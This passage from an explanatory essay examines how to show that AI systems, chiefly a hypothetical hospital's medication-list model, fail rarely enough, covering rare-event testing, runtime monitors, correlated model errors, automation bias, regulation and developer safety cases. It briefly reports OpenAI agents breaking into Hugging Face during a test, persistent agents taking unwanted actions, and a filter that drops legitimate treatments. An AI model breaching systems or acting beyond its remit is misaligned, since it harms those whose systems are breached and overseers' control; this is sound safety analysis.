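The formula also holds only if the judge recognises every failure. If the specialists notice only 80% of severe errors, the hospital needs 37,445 clean lists instead of 29,956. No number of lists is enough for an error that the judge can't see at all, such as a wrong dose in the record that the specialists use as their reference. A judge who wrongly flags 1 correct list in 1,000 will also produce about 30 false alarms in the test, compared with 3 real errors if the system's error rate is at the limit, so someone has to review each flagged case. Using a language model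 as the judge saves time but makes missed errors and false alarms harder to rule out, as the chatbot triage tests showed.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), quotes Strigini, who defends RAND's conclusion but notes that the calculation assumes the car and the pattern of driving don't change. A hospital that tests on 40 new patients a day needs two years to reach its target. If the developer replaces the model every six months, the hospital can test each version on only about 7,300 lists, and a record with no failures supports a failure rate below 1 in 2,400 at best. The hospital could pool results from several versions only if it had some other reason to think that they fail equally rarely.

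### Counting what was known before

Hospitals usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, such as a hazard analysis, results from an earlier version or reports from other hospitals. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but the usual methods require a complete *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in such detail. Researchers at City University London, including Littlewood, therefore developed *conservative Bayesian inference*. Assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

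In a simple version, the assessors are confident to a degree θ, before the test, that the failure probability is at most ε, which is lower than the target b. The least favourable prior then puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where a bad system is most likely to pass. After n clean trials, the probability that the system meets its target is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

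If the hospital is already 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, it needs about 8,300 clean lists to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. That is little more than a quarter of the original test. If it starts out only 50% confident, it needs about 32,700 lists, so such weak prior evidence doesn't shorten the test.

Somebody has to justify the 90%, which is hard for a language model because knowing how it was built reveals little about how often it gets doses wrong. The method also works poorly after even one failure, because the least favourable prior puts the 90% on a system that never fails, and the failure rules that out. The assessors can then claim nothing unless they can also defend a minimum failure rate.

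### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to change the model so that it fails more often, and then correct for the change. This is *importance sampling*, an old technique that researchers have recently applied to language models. Take a model that writes 30 mg instead of 3 mg in 1 of every million drafts for a particular patient. Ordinary sampling would need millions of drafts to find even a few examples. A modified copy might make the mistake in 1 of every 10 drafts. Because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, the tester can work out how much less likely the original model was to write each faulty draft, and weight the draft accordingly. If 1,000 drafts from the copy contain 100 such mistakes and each was 100,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is

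100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million.

Angell and colleagues made their modified copies by *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal values towards a chosen behaviour while it writes. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would need 10 to 20 times as many samples. Most of their work concerned harmful requests, but they also tested two small models on 20 questions likely to provoke hallucinations. The advantage was smaller for hallucinations than for flattery, because the hallucinations were more common.

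In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to estimate a probability that low with a standard error of 10%. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. For most of the 319 events they tested, such as a certain token appearing somewhere in a short text, they could check the estimate by a separate calculation. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method used less than 1/800 of the computing that ordinary sampling would need, including training. Once they had trained the copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 128 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

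An estimate that is off by a factor of 15 can still help show whether a failure happens once in a million drafts or once in a billion, but it is much less useful for a hospital whose failure rate is close to its target. The compute savings also shrank for more complicated events. They were at most 35-fold for combinations of three tokens, and for the more common combinations, training used more compute than it saved.

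The most serious weakness is that the modified copy may find only some of the ways a failure can happen. The model might write 30 mg because it misreads "3.0" or because it repeats a figure from an old note. If the copy learns only the first mistake and the second is nine times as common, the estimate will usually be a tenth of the true rate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostic for unstable estimates can miss this error, because it uses only the failures that the copy has produced.

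Because of this danger, they measure error in powers of ten, so that a tenfold underestimate counts as much as a tenfold overestimate. Ordinary relative squared error would give an estimate ten times too high an error of 81, but an estimate of zero an error of only 1. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another family of scoring rules for the same purpose.

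Some methods don't require a modified copy of the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes one that samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished texts that look likely to end in the rare event. It identifies these texts using signals inside the model, so a hospital that only rents access to a model could not easily use it. Activation steering and retraining need the model's weights too. Developers could run such tests for their customers, but only if somebody tells them which failures matter on a ward.

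### From one patient to many

These estimates mostly concern a single fixed input, whereas a hospital needs to know about all its patients. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a bad answer for each of a few hundred queries and extrapolated to the worst query in a much larger set. They observed that the logarithm of the highest probability moves toward zero by a steady proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 patient records had a failure probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 had 10^−4, the exponent would have moved a third of the way to zero. Moving it by another third gives 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000.

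Their forecasts about misuse, made from 900 queries to 90,000, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In a broader set of tests on the worst query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The method fits a line to the ten highest values, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. It also assumes that later queries come from the same source. The hospital would have had no warning about dialysis patients if the test contained none. Dorman and Gillman (2026) argue more generally in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent at the scale on which people use these models.

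### Simulation, staged release and proof

If the hospital knows which patients are difficult, it can test more of them. A random sample of 5,000 patients would include only about 100 on dialysis. If the hospital tested 5,000 dialysis patients' lists instead, it would probably find about 25 severe errors, a rate of 1 in 200. Dialysis patients make up 2% of all patients, so their errors alone would come to 1 per 10,000 lists overall, the most the target allows. This calculation works only if the hospital knows what share of its patients are on dialysis. A test that just makes conditions harder shows how a system fails but not how often it will fail in use.

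A small hospital may not have records from 5,000 dialysis patients and might test on simulated records instead. Simulation can also show how faults spread. Pan and colleagues describe a study that planted errors in a simulated car's object detection and positioning, and found that models treating the two modules' errors as independent fitted the results worse. But a simulator needs testing too. If simulated and real records both lead to a severe mistake in 1 of 200 drafts, the simulator is probably adequate for common mistakes. For a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 real records, the hospital has almost no real cases to check the simulator against.

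Staged release collects evidence from real use while limiting the harm. The hospital might first let doctors write the lists as before and only compare the system's versions with theirs. After 3,000 clean lists, the upper bound on the rate of severe errors is about 1 in 1,000, so giving the system's lists to the next 3,000 patients should lead to at most about 3 severe errors on average. If those lists are also clean, the bound halves and the next stage can be twice as large, with the same limit on expected errors. The patients in each stage bear some of the risk of the test, and the hospital has to follow them up after discharge because an unreported error would count as a success.

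*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input, so it does not rely on sampling. Nobody can do this for a language model's medication lists, because there is no complete specification of a correct list. It is feasible for a small program that blocks any warfarin dose above a fixed limit. The proof would hold for any number of lists, but it would not show that the limit is right for the patient or that every list passes through the program.

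## What can stop a failure before it does harm?

A program that blocks any warfarin dose above a fixed limit is useful even if nobody knows how often the language model recommending doses would exceed that limit. Safety engineers have always had to use parts they could not fully trust. They usually contain failures with a simple monitor that can switch to a backup, with duplicate systems, or with a person who checks the result. All three methods can work with AI, but each is less effective than it seems.

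### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

Aviation engineers call the combination of a monitor and a backup *runtime assurance*. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe it as a way to use a component that nobody can approve to the standard its job requires. It works in four steps:

1. The AI component takes in data and proposes an action.
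2. A monitor, which engineers have built to a higher standard, checks the data, the proposed action or both for signs of danger.
3. If the monitor finds nothing wrong, a switch lets the action through.
4. If it finds a problem, the switch hands over to a conventional fallback that can keep the system safe.

Some fighter jets already carry such a system, Auto GCAS, which prevents crashes into the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and that the complex component it monitors is the human pilot. The hypothetical hospital could set up its discharge lists in a similar way.

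| Part | Auto GCAS | Discharge lists |
|---|---|---|
| Complex component | The pilot | The language model |
| Monitor | Compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain | Compares each dose with the record and with a fixed limit |
| Switch | Takes the controls at the last moment | Withholds the draft |
| Fallback | An automatic roll and climb | A doctor writes the list by hand |

This design is attractive because engineers can concentrate their effort on the small parts, the monitor and the fallback. Civil aviation grades functions from A to E by how serious their failure would be, and level A requires the most rigorous development. With conventional software, engineers can build the two small parts to level A and the complicated part only to level C.

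Fenn and colleagues find the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation compelling, but they doubt that the approach carries over to AI. Under current practice, the AI would still have to reach level C, and there is no agreed way to show that it does. The monitor would have to detect every dangerous failure of the AI under all operating conditions. Engineers would have to show that no failure of the AI could disable the monitor. Separating the monitor from the AI may meet this last requirement, but the researchers consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two.

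### The monitor has no answer key

Auto GCAS has an easy test because a map gives the height of the ground and flying into the ground is always wrong. Most monitors for AI have no standard this definite to check against.

The example patient should take 3 mg of warfarin a day until her antibiotic course ends and 5 mg afterwards. If the model writes 30 mg, the fixed limit stops it. If the model writes 5 mg from the first day, the limit does not catch the error, because 5 mg is an ordinary dose. Comparing the draft with the record would reveal the mistake if the record is right and the monitor can read it. But the doctor may have explained the temporary dose only in a note, and a simple program that looks for one dose per drug could then reject the correct list and accept the wrong one. A monitor that understood the note would need most of the model's own abilities, and the hospital would have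 to find a way to trust the monitor too.

The problem is worse for perception. A monitor for a pedestrian detector has no independent list of the pedestrians in the road. Fenn and colleagues consider several things it could watch instead:

- **The AI's inputs.** The monitor can reject images unlike those the AI learned from, but many programs that do this are themselves products of machine learning. Nor can they easily catch an image that looks familiar and still defeats the AI.
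- **The AI's outputs.** Engineers then have to define a safe output without reference to what the camera saw.
- **The surroundings, through a separate sensor.** A light meter could show when it is too dark for the camera. This works only for conditions that engineers already know to be a problem.

A mathematical guarantee can leave the same gap. Image models usually draw a box around each object they find, and one published method enlarges these boxes enough to guarantee that the whole object lies inside. The proof covers only objects the model has found, because a missed pedestrian has no box to enlarge.

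*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. It proposes letting the monitor use the AI's own outputs and reports that this design preserves its formal safety guarantees. Designers normally forbid this because a monitor that relies on the AI may repeat its mistakes. Anyone who allows it has to prove that the guarantees still hold when the AI's output is wrong.

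### Why not use the fallback all the time?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* why the backup in runtime assurance is not the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance.

Usually the backup is safe but less useful than the main system. Auto GCAS can keep a jet from hitting the ground but cannot complete the jet's mission. Sometimes the main system is used because it is more efficient. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for drones that combines neural networks with a conventional lookup table, which takes over where the networks perform poorly. The table could in principle do the whole job, but the networks need much less memory and power.

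The hospital's fallback takes doctors' time and introduces some errors of its own. Suppose that 10,000 drafts contain 10 severe errors and that the monitor stops 8 of them. Including false alarms, the monitor withholds 500 drafts, and doctors write those lists by hand. If a tired doctor makes a severe error in 1 of every 250 lists, those 500 lists contain 2. The pharmacist then receives 4 severe errors instead of 10: the 2 that the monitor missed and the 2 that doctors made.

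A stricter monitor could make things worse. If it stopped 9 of the 10 errors but withheld 2,500 drafts, the doctors would add 10 errors of their own and the pharmacist would receive 11. A monitor's catch rate is therefore little help in judging its value without its false-alarm rate and the error rate of the fallback.

### Two models, one mistake

Redundancy lets the hospital detect errors without already having the correct answer, because it can have two models draft each list and look for differences. If each model makes a severe error in 1 of 1,000 lists, both will make one on the same list in 1 of 1,000,000, but only if their errors are independent.

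In other industries, backups have failed together because they shared a weakness. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators. Aircraft makers try to avoid shared weaknesses by using different designs. Boeing, for instance, put three makes of processor in each of the 777's main flight computers.

Running several independently written versions of a program protects against failure less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more than independent errors would produce. Some inputs were harder than others, so programmers working separately still made mistakes on the same ones.

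Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

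Some of this agreement may come from the test questions themselves. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the right one. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, so models that err are more likely to make the same error than they would be on a medication list, which can be wrong in many ways. Still, the trend is a reason to doubt that two excellent models will give independent opinions.

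For the hospital, suppose that the second model errs on 30% of the lists that the first gets wrong, and makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases. Of the 10 severe errors in 10,000 drafts, 10 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.8 would then produce no disagreement. If the models' errors were independent, the second model would err on only 1 in 1,000 of those lists, and 0.006 severe errors would go undetected. The correlation makes undetected errors 300 times as common, though comparing the models' lists would still expose most of the severe errors.

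A safeguard that works differently from the model is usually a better choice than a second model. A short program that adds up each drug's weekly dose can't understand a doctor's note, but it won't misread an abbreviation as the model might. McDermid and colleagues suggest applying the same thinking to general-purpose models by asking which of their guardrails could fail together.

### The pharmacist's attention

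The hospital's most important safeguard is the pharmacist. If the model makes a severe error in 1 of 1,000 lists and she misses 1 in 10 of those errors, the hospital just meets its target of 1 list in 10,000 reaching a patient with a severe error. If growing trust in the model leads her to miss half of them, the rate rises to 1 list in 2,000, five times the target.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence should override it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers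 had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. Part of the gap reflects the loss of good help, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none.

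An earlier and larger experiment separates the two effects. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and 11.3 points lower when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the harm, which suggests that explanations may not solve the problem.

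Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by an AI's errors, but they still miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. It is therefore plausible to assume that a pharmacist would miss half of the model's errors.

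None of these experiments measures what happens on a ward. The participants may have been careless because no real patient was at risk. On the other hand, they saw wrong advice often, as in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The hospital's model makes a severe error only once in 1,000 lists. People generally find rare targets harder to spot, so a working pharmacist could do worse than the participants.

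The hospital could measure her performance by planting errors, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. With 40 discharges a day, the model's own severe errors would appear about once every 25 days, so collecting 30 of them would take two years. The hospital could plant 30 errors in a month, but the software would have to remove every one she misses before the nurse prints the list.

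It could also ask her to decide on the riskiest doses before she sees the draft. That would protect her independence but use up some of the time the model was supposed to save. Managers also have to make disagreement easy. Habli and colleagues note that people cannot oversee an AI properly in an organisation where they do not feel safe to contradict it.

### Losing the skill to take over

A person who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at the task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find polyps during *colonoscopy*, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared only procedures done without AI, 795 from before its introduction and 648 from after. The share in which doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

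Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall is striking. But this was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in the meantime. It would take further studies to show how much of the fall came from lost skill.

If the effect is real, it weakens two safeguards. The hospital relies on people to notice the model's mistakes and to write lists by hand when the monitor withholds a draft or the service is down. Doctors who no longer practise these skills may do both less well, so the monitor and the human check have a common cause of failure that a circuit diagram would not show.

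Airlines faced this problem long before the current AI systems. In 2013 the FAA encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because continuous use of automation could erode their skills. The hospital could similarly have doctors write some lists without the model and compare the error rate on those lists from year to year.

### What regulators allow

The Federal Aviation Administration wants companies to use AI first in functions whose failure would have minor consequences, and to gain experience there before moving on to critical ones. It gives priority to AI that doesn't change while in service, because each new version can then go through a safety assessment. In 2024, it thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne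 Systems* (2026), which reports on research done up to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ties the amount of evidence required to how much people rely on the AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. For the discharge lists, the exemption would depend on the pharmacist verifying each draft independently, and glancing at a draft before approving it would not count.

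EASA also warns that a human in the loop is not an adequate safeguard without training, suitable alerts, a way to override the system and a realistic chance to recover from its errors. The agency proposed detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, it published draft guidance that extends to operations in which the human is remote or absent, where a safety case can no longer rely on a human check.

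In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators also grade AI systems by how much autonomy a system has and how serious its failure would be. Under this approach, a program that sorts maintenance reports would need far less evidence than one that could interfere with shutting down a reactor. The paper's principles are not binding.

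*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with agencies from six other countries. CISA also warns that AI can undermine a plant's existing protection if its model of the industrial process becomes less accurate over time or if it bypasses safety procedures.

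This advice still leaves room for AI in a dangerous plant. An AI system could adjust the temperature of a chemical reactor to save energy while a separate pressure switch, with no connection to the AI, shuts the process down if the pressure rises too far. The AI may then be wrong fairly often without hurting anyone, as long as it cannot change the switch's setting. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend that agents have no power to waive the rules that limit their actions.

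### When a weak part can sit in a safe system

A weak component is tolerable when several independent failures would have to happen together before anyone is hurt, and the system can reach a safe state in time and stay there. The chemical plant meets both conditions if the pressure switch works and the process is harmless once stopped.

The second condition is easy to overlook. The three reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and without power the plant could not cool it enough. An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight either, so its fallback system must be able to keep it flying.

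For the hospital, the safe state is to keep a patient on the ward until someone has written her list. With the monitor described above, 2 of the 40 patients discharged each day would have to wait for a doctor, which is inconvenient but safe. If the model's service fails for a whole day, all 40 have to wait and new patients cannot get a bed, so the hospital needs enough people who can still write lists by hand. Robotaxis in Wuhan caused a similar problem when they stopped all over the city and blocked the roads, although stopping is safe for a single car.

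If the hospital has both a monitor and a pharmacist, it can meet its target even when the pharmacist misses more of the model's errors. Without the monitor, she can miss no more than 1 in 10 of them. With it, 2 severe errors remain in every 10,000 of the model's drafts, and doctors add 2 in the lists they write. If she still catches 9 in 10 of the doctors' errors, 0.2 of those reach patients, so the hospital meets its target even if she misses 4 in 10 of the model's. She has this extra margin only if the errors the monitor misses are no harder for her to spot than the rest. A wrong dose in the record would lead the model, the monitor and the pharmacist to the same mistake, and adding a fourth check against the same record would not help.

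## Should a model developer's safety case cover malfunctions?

The hospital can put a monitor and a pharmacist between the language model and the patient, but it did not build the model and has no say in when the model changes. The hospital might reasonably want the developer to show both that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon and that it is dependable. The first proposals for safety cases in advanced AI left open whether a developer's safety case should cover dependability.

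### How the gap arose

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on another AI system's judgment that the model is safe. All four concern catastrophes, which the paper defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

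In their sketch later that year, Buhl and colleagues chose an inability argument for practical reasons. Developers were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities, and they came close to making such an argument in the reports they published with new models. The paper lists malfunctions among the open problems because they are "less closely tied to dangerous capabilities".

It also predicts that inability arguments will become less important as models grow more capable and cross the thresholds. That shift won't necessarily help the hospital. A trustworthiness argument comes closest to what the hospital needs, and McDermid and colleagues compare this kind of argument to the carmakers' work on functional insufficiencies. But researchers have mostly used it to assess whether a model would misuse a dangerous ability, not whether it copies a dose correctly.

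Buhl and colleagues also say that a developer can avoid covering malfunctions in some uses, such as medical diagnosis, by declaring those uses out of scope. They add in a footnote that the developer may then have to explain how it will prevent those uses. Without that explanation, the exclusion means little, because tens of millions of people a day already ask ChatGPT about their health.

### An argument that worse models pass more easily

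In an inability argument, the developer measures a dangerous ability and claims that the score is below some limit. Anything that lowers the score strengthens the argument, so a model that wrote random words would pass. Suppose a hospital can choose between two models, and its pharmacist catches 98% of severe mistakes (an invented figure).

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of weapons knowledge (limit 50%) | 20% | 60% |
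| Inability argument | Succeeds | Fails |
| Drafts with a severe mistake | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe errors reaching patients per 10,000 lists | 4 | 0.2 |

The inability argument is enough to justify releasing the smaller model, even though its severe error rate is four times the hospital's target of 1 per 10,000 lists. The larger model would meet the target easily, but its developer has to add safeguards and make a different argument before releasing it. Smaller models are not always worse on a ward, but the test result does not indicate which ones are.

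Safeguards against dangerous capabilities can cause malfunctions. Botulinum toxin is a potential biological weapon, but doctors also inject it to treat muscle spasms. A filter that stops a model from discussing the toxin might cause the model to leave the treatment off a patient's medication list. The developer's safety case would count the filter as a protection, and nobody would have to examine how it affects medication lists.

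### What developers' own rules cover

Most leading developers have published a *safety framework*, a company policy for handling severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and describes them as commitments to evaluate models for severe risks and reduce them.

OpenAI has explained its selection of risks in the most detail. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three categories met these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

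A fatal dosing error is plausible, measurable and irremediable. But it kills one person at a time, so it isn't severe in OpenAI's sense, and it isn't new, because doctors and pharmacists made such errors long before AI. The criteria therefore seem to exclude ordinary malfunctions, however many there are. This may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 after a new model, Astra, came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

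Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which McDermid and colleagues reviewed, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in the same year. It adopted the traditional definition, in which a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", but it aimed to establish a limit on the probability of catastrophe, a conclusion that largely left out the application and the environment.

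OpenAI returned to the subject in September 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing an advanced training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures such as stronger barriers around test environments, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitors that can pause a run. These measures address misaligned agents. The guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company, so they would not apply to a hospital's use of the model.

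According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. The company wants its monitors to detect "mistakes or unsafe behavior", so they may catch some malfunctions, but a monitor designed to detect an agent attacking a server is unlikely to detect an error that changes 3 mg to 30 mg.

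Developers may still work on ordinary errors. OpenAI states that its wider safety work covers many harms below the severe level, and every developer has a commercial reason to make its models more accurate. But a hospital lacks an argument about those errors that it or a reviewer could check.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use the term *upstream* safety for the developers' approach of studying a model mostly apart from any particular use. They use *downstream* safety for the older engineering approach of starting from a use and its hazards.

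The same failure rate can be acceptable under one approach and unacceptable under the other. In some upstream tests, attackers get past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts, whereas a downstream engineer may need a system to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. McDermid and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the upstream figure is acceptable without knowing the context. For example, a model that gives a wrong answer 10% of the time could be fine for suggesting film titles.

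McDermid and colleagues would like the model developer's upstream work to feed into the downstream work of companies that use the model. For example, a developer might know that its model does worse on inputs unlike its training data. A carmaker can turn that general weakness into specific questions. If the model was trained on French roads, does Germany have road signs that were not in the training data? Do the signs that look the same also mean the same, and are they the same size, so that the car can read them from the same distance? The carmaker can answer these questions, but it needs the developer to tell it about the weakness. McDermid and colleagues admit that turning general weaknesses into specific hazards like this is still a research problem.

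Habli and colleagues are more critical. They call the work on large-scale risks "significant and essential", but see major gaps between it and the immediate harm that general-purpose models can do inside safety-critical products. They also argue that a model does not cause harm on its own. Even the standard example of a dangerous capability, helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, requires a person with hostile intentions and access to materials. If context matters when assessing that risk, it is odd to ignore it when assessing the risks of using a model in a hospital.

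The newest criticism concerns the threshold at which a flaw counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) asks, for example, whether a model's slightly wrong learned goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or once someone can foresee a certain number of deaths. It also asks who decides. In older industries, a flaw that could kill one person is already a hazard, and its severity affects how much effort engineers put into controlling it.

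Feakins and colleagues also object to developers writing a safety case only after a model is finished. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not just because the engines passed their tests. A developer that argues from tests alone is saying only that it looked for problems and found none. This argument is particularly weak for malfunctions, because even a few thousand tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

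These criticisms are less independent than they look. Habli co-wrote all three papers, and most of his co-authors work with him at the University of York, a centre of safety case research. People who have spent their careers on a method can be expected to recommend it. The safety argument that Feakins and colleagues sketch is also incomplete. Under the goal of avoiding a "catastrophic impact", it includes two hazardous events, deception by the model and help with weapons, but it doesn't cover malfunctions such as a wrong dose either.

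### What only the developer knows

The better reason for involving the developer is that it has information nobody else can get. It knows what data the model was trained on, which errors its testers found, which of those it left unfixed, and when it is about to change the model. When Claude had serving faults in 2025, Anthropic's engineers had known for eight months that their software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and customers had no way to find out.

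Developers also see failures first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and then restored limited access. The failures were unwanted actions by a persistent agent, so some may count as misalignment rather than malfunction. But a hospital buying an agent for long tasks would want a list of them however they are classified.

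Buhl and colleagues use this advantage to argue for safety cases in general. They reason that when a company knows far more than its regulator, it is more efficient to make the company work out what is safe. They add that some of a developer's knowledge may be hard to pass on even if the law requires it. An engineer may have a well-founded sense that the model is unreliable with tables but no test result to support it.

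The developer is also the only party that can see all its customers at once. The invented hospital discharges 40 patients a day, so at its target rate one severe error reaches a patient about every 250 days. If a new version of the model triples that rate, the interval falls to about 83 days, and the hospital may need a year or more to be sure that the rate has changed. If 2,000 such hospitals used the model, their combined total would rise from 8 severe errors a day to 24, and anyone who saw all the reports would notice within days. The developer could collect those reports if hospitals recognised their errors and sent them in.

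### A context the developer cannot see

A developer could fairly reply that it has never seen the ward and doesn't know how doctors there write their notes or how tired the pharmacist is. The critics themselves say these details determine whether a wrong answer hurts anyone. If the developer claimed that its model was safe for medication lists, it would be guessing. A hospital that trusted the guess might drop its own checks, so a false safety argument might be worse than none.

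One of McDermid's team advised on an electric motor whose supplier had the same difficulty, because it did not know how carmakers would arrange the motors. If a motor that drives the whole axle suddenly stops, the car loses power evenly, but if the motor drives only the left wheel, the car may pull to one side. The supplier can measure how often the motor stops, but it can't say how dangerous that is. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

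This is a good argument against claiming that the model is safe in a hospital, but it doesn't apply to claims about the model itself. The motor's supplier can still tell the carmaker how often the motor stopped, at what temperatures and loads, and what the supplier assumed about the car. The carmaker then has to check those assumptions against its own design. Similarly, a developer can report that its model begins to omit items when a list has more than 30 entries, even if it doesn't know whether a missing item would be an eye drop or warfarin.

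### Does existing law already cover it?

Hospitals, carmakers and airlines have regulators who understand their work. A developer could argue that these regulators already deal with malfunctions, and that a second set of rules for the model would duplicate what the regulators do and make it unclear who is responsible.

Much in the EU's AI Act supports this argument. For *high-risk* AI systems, which include many medical devices, Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health and safety throughout the system's life. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness, and the provider has to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, and the Act's definition of a serious incident expressly includes a malfunction that leads to death or serious harm. For medical devices, providers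 mostly report injuries under the existing device rules instead.

But the provider of a high-risk system is usually not the developer of the model inside it. If a software company builds the discharge system on someone else's language model, the software company is the provider. Under Article 25, a hospital that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become the provider itself. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore be enough to remove that duty, much as a line in a safety case's scope could exclude medical diagnosis.

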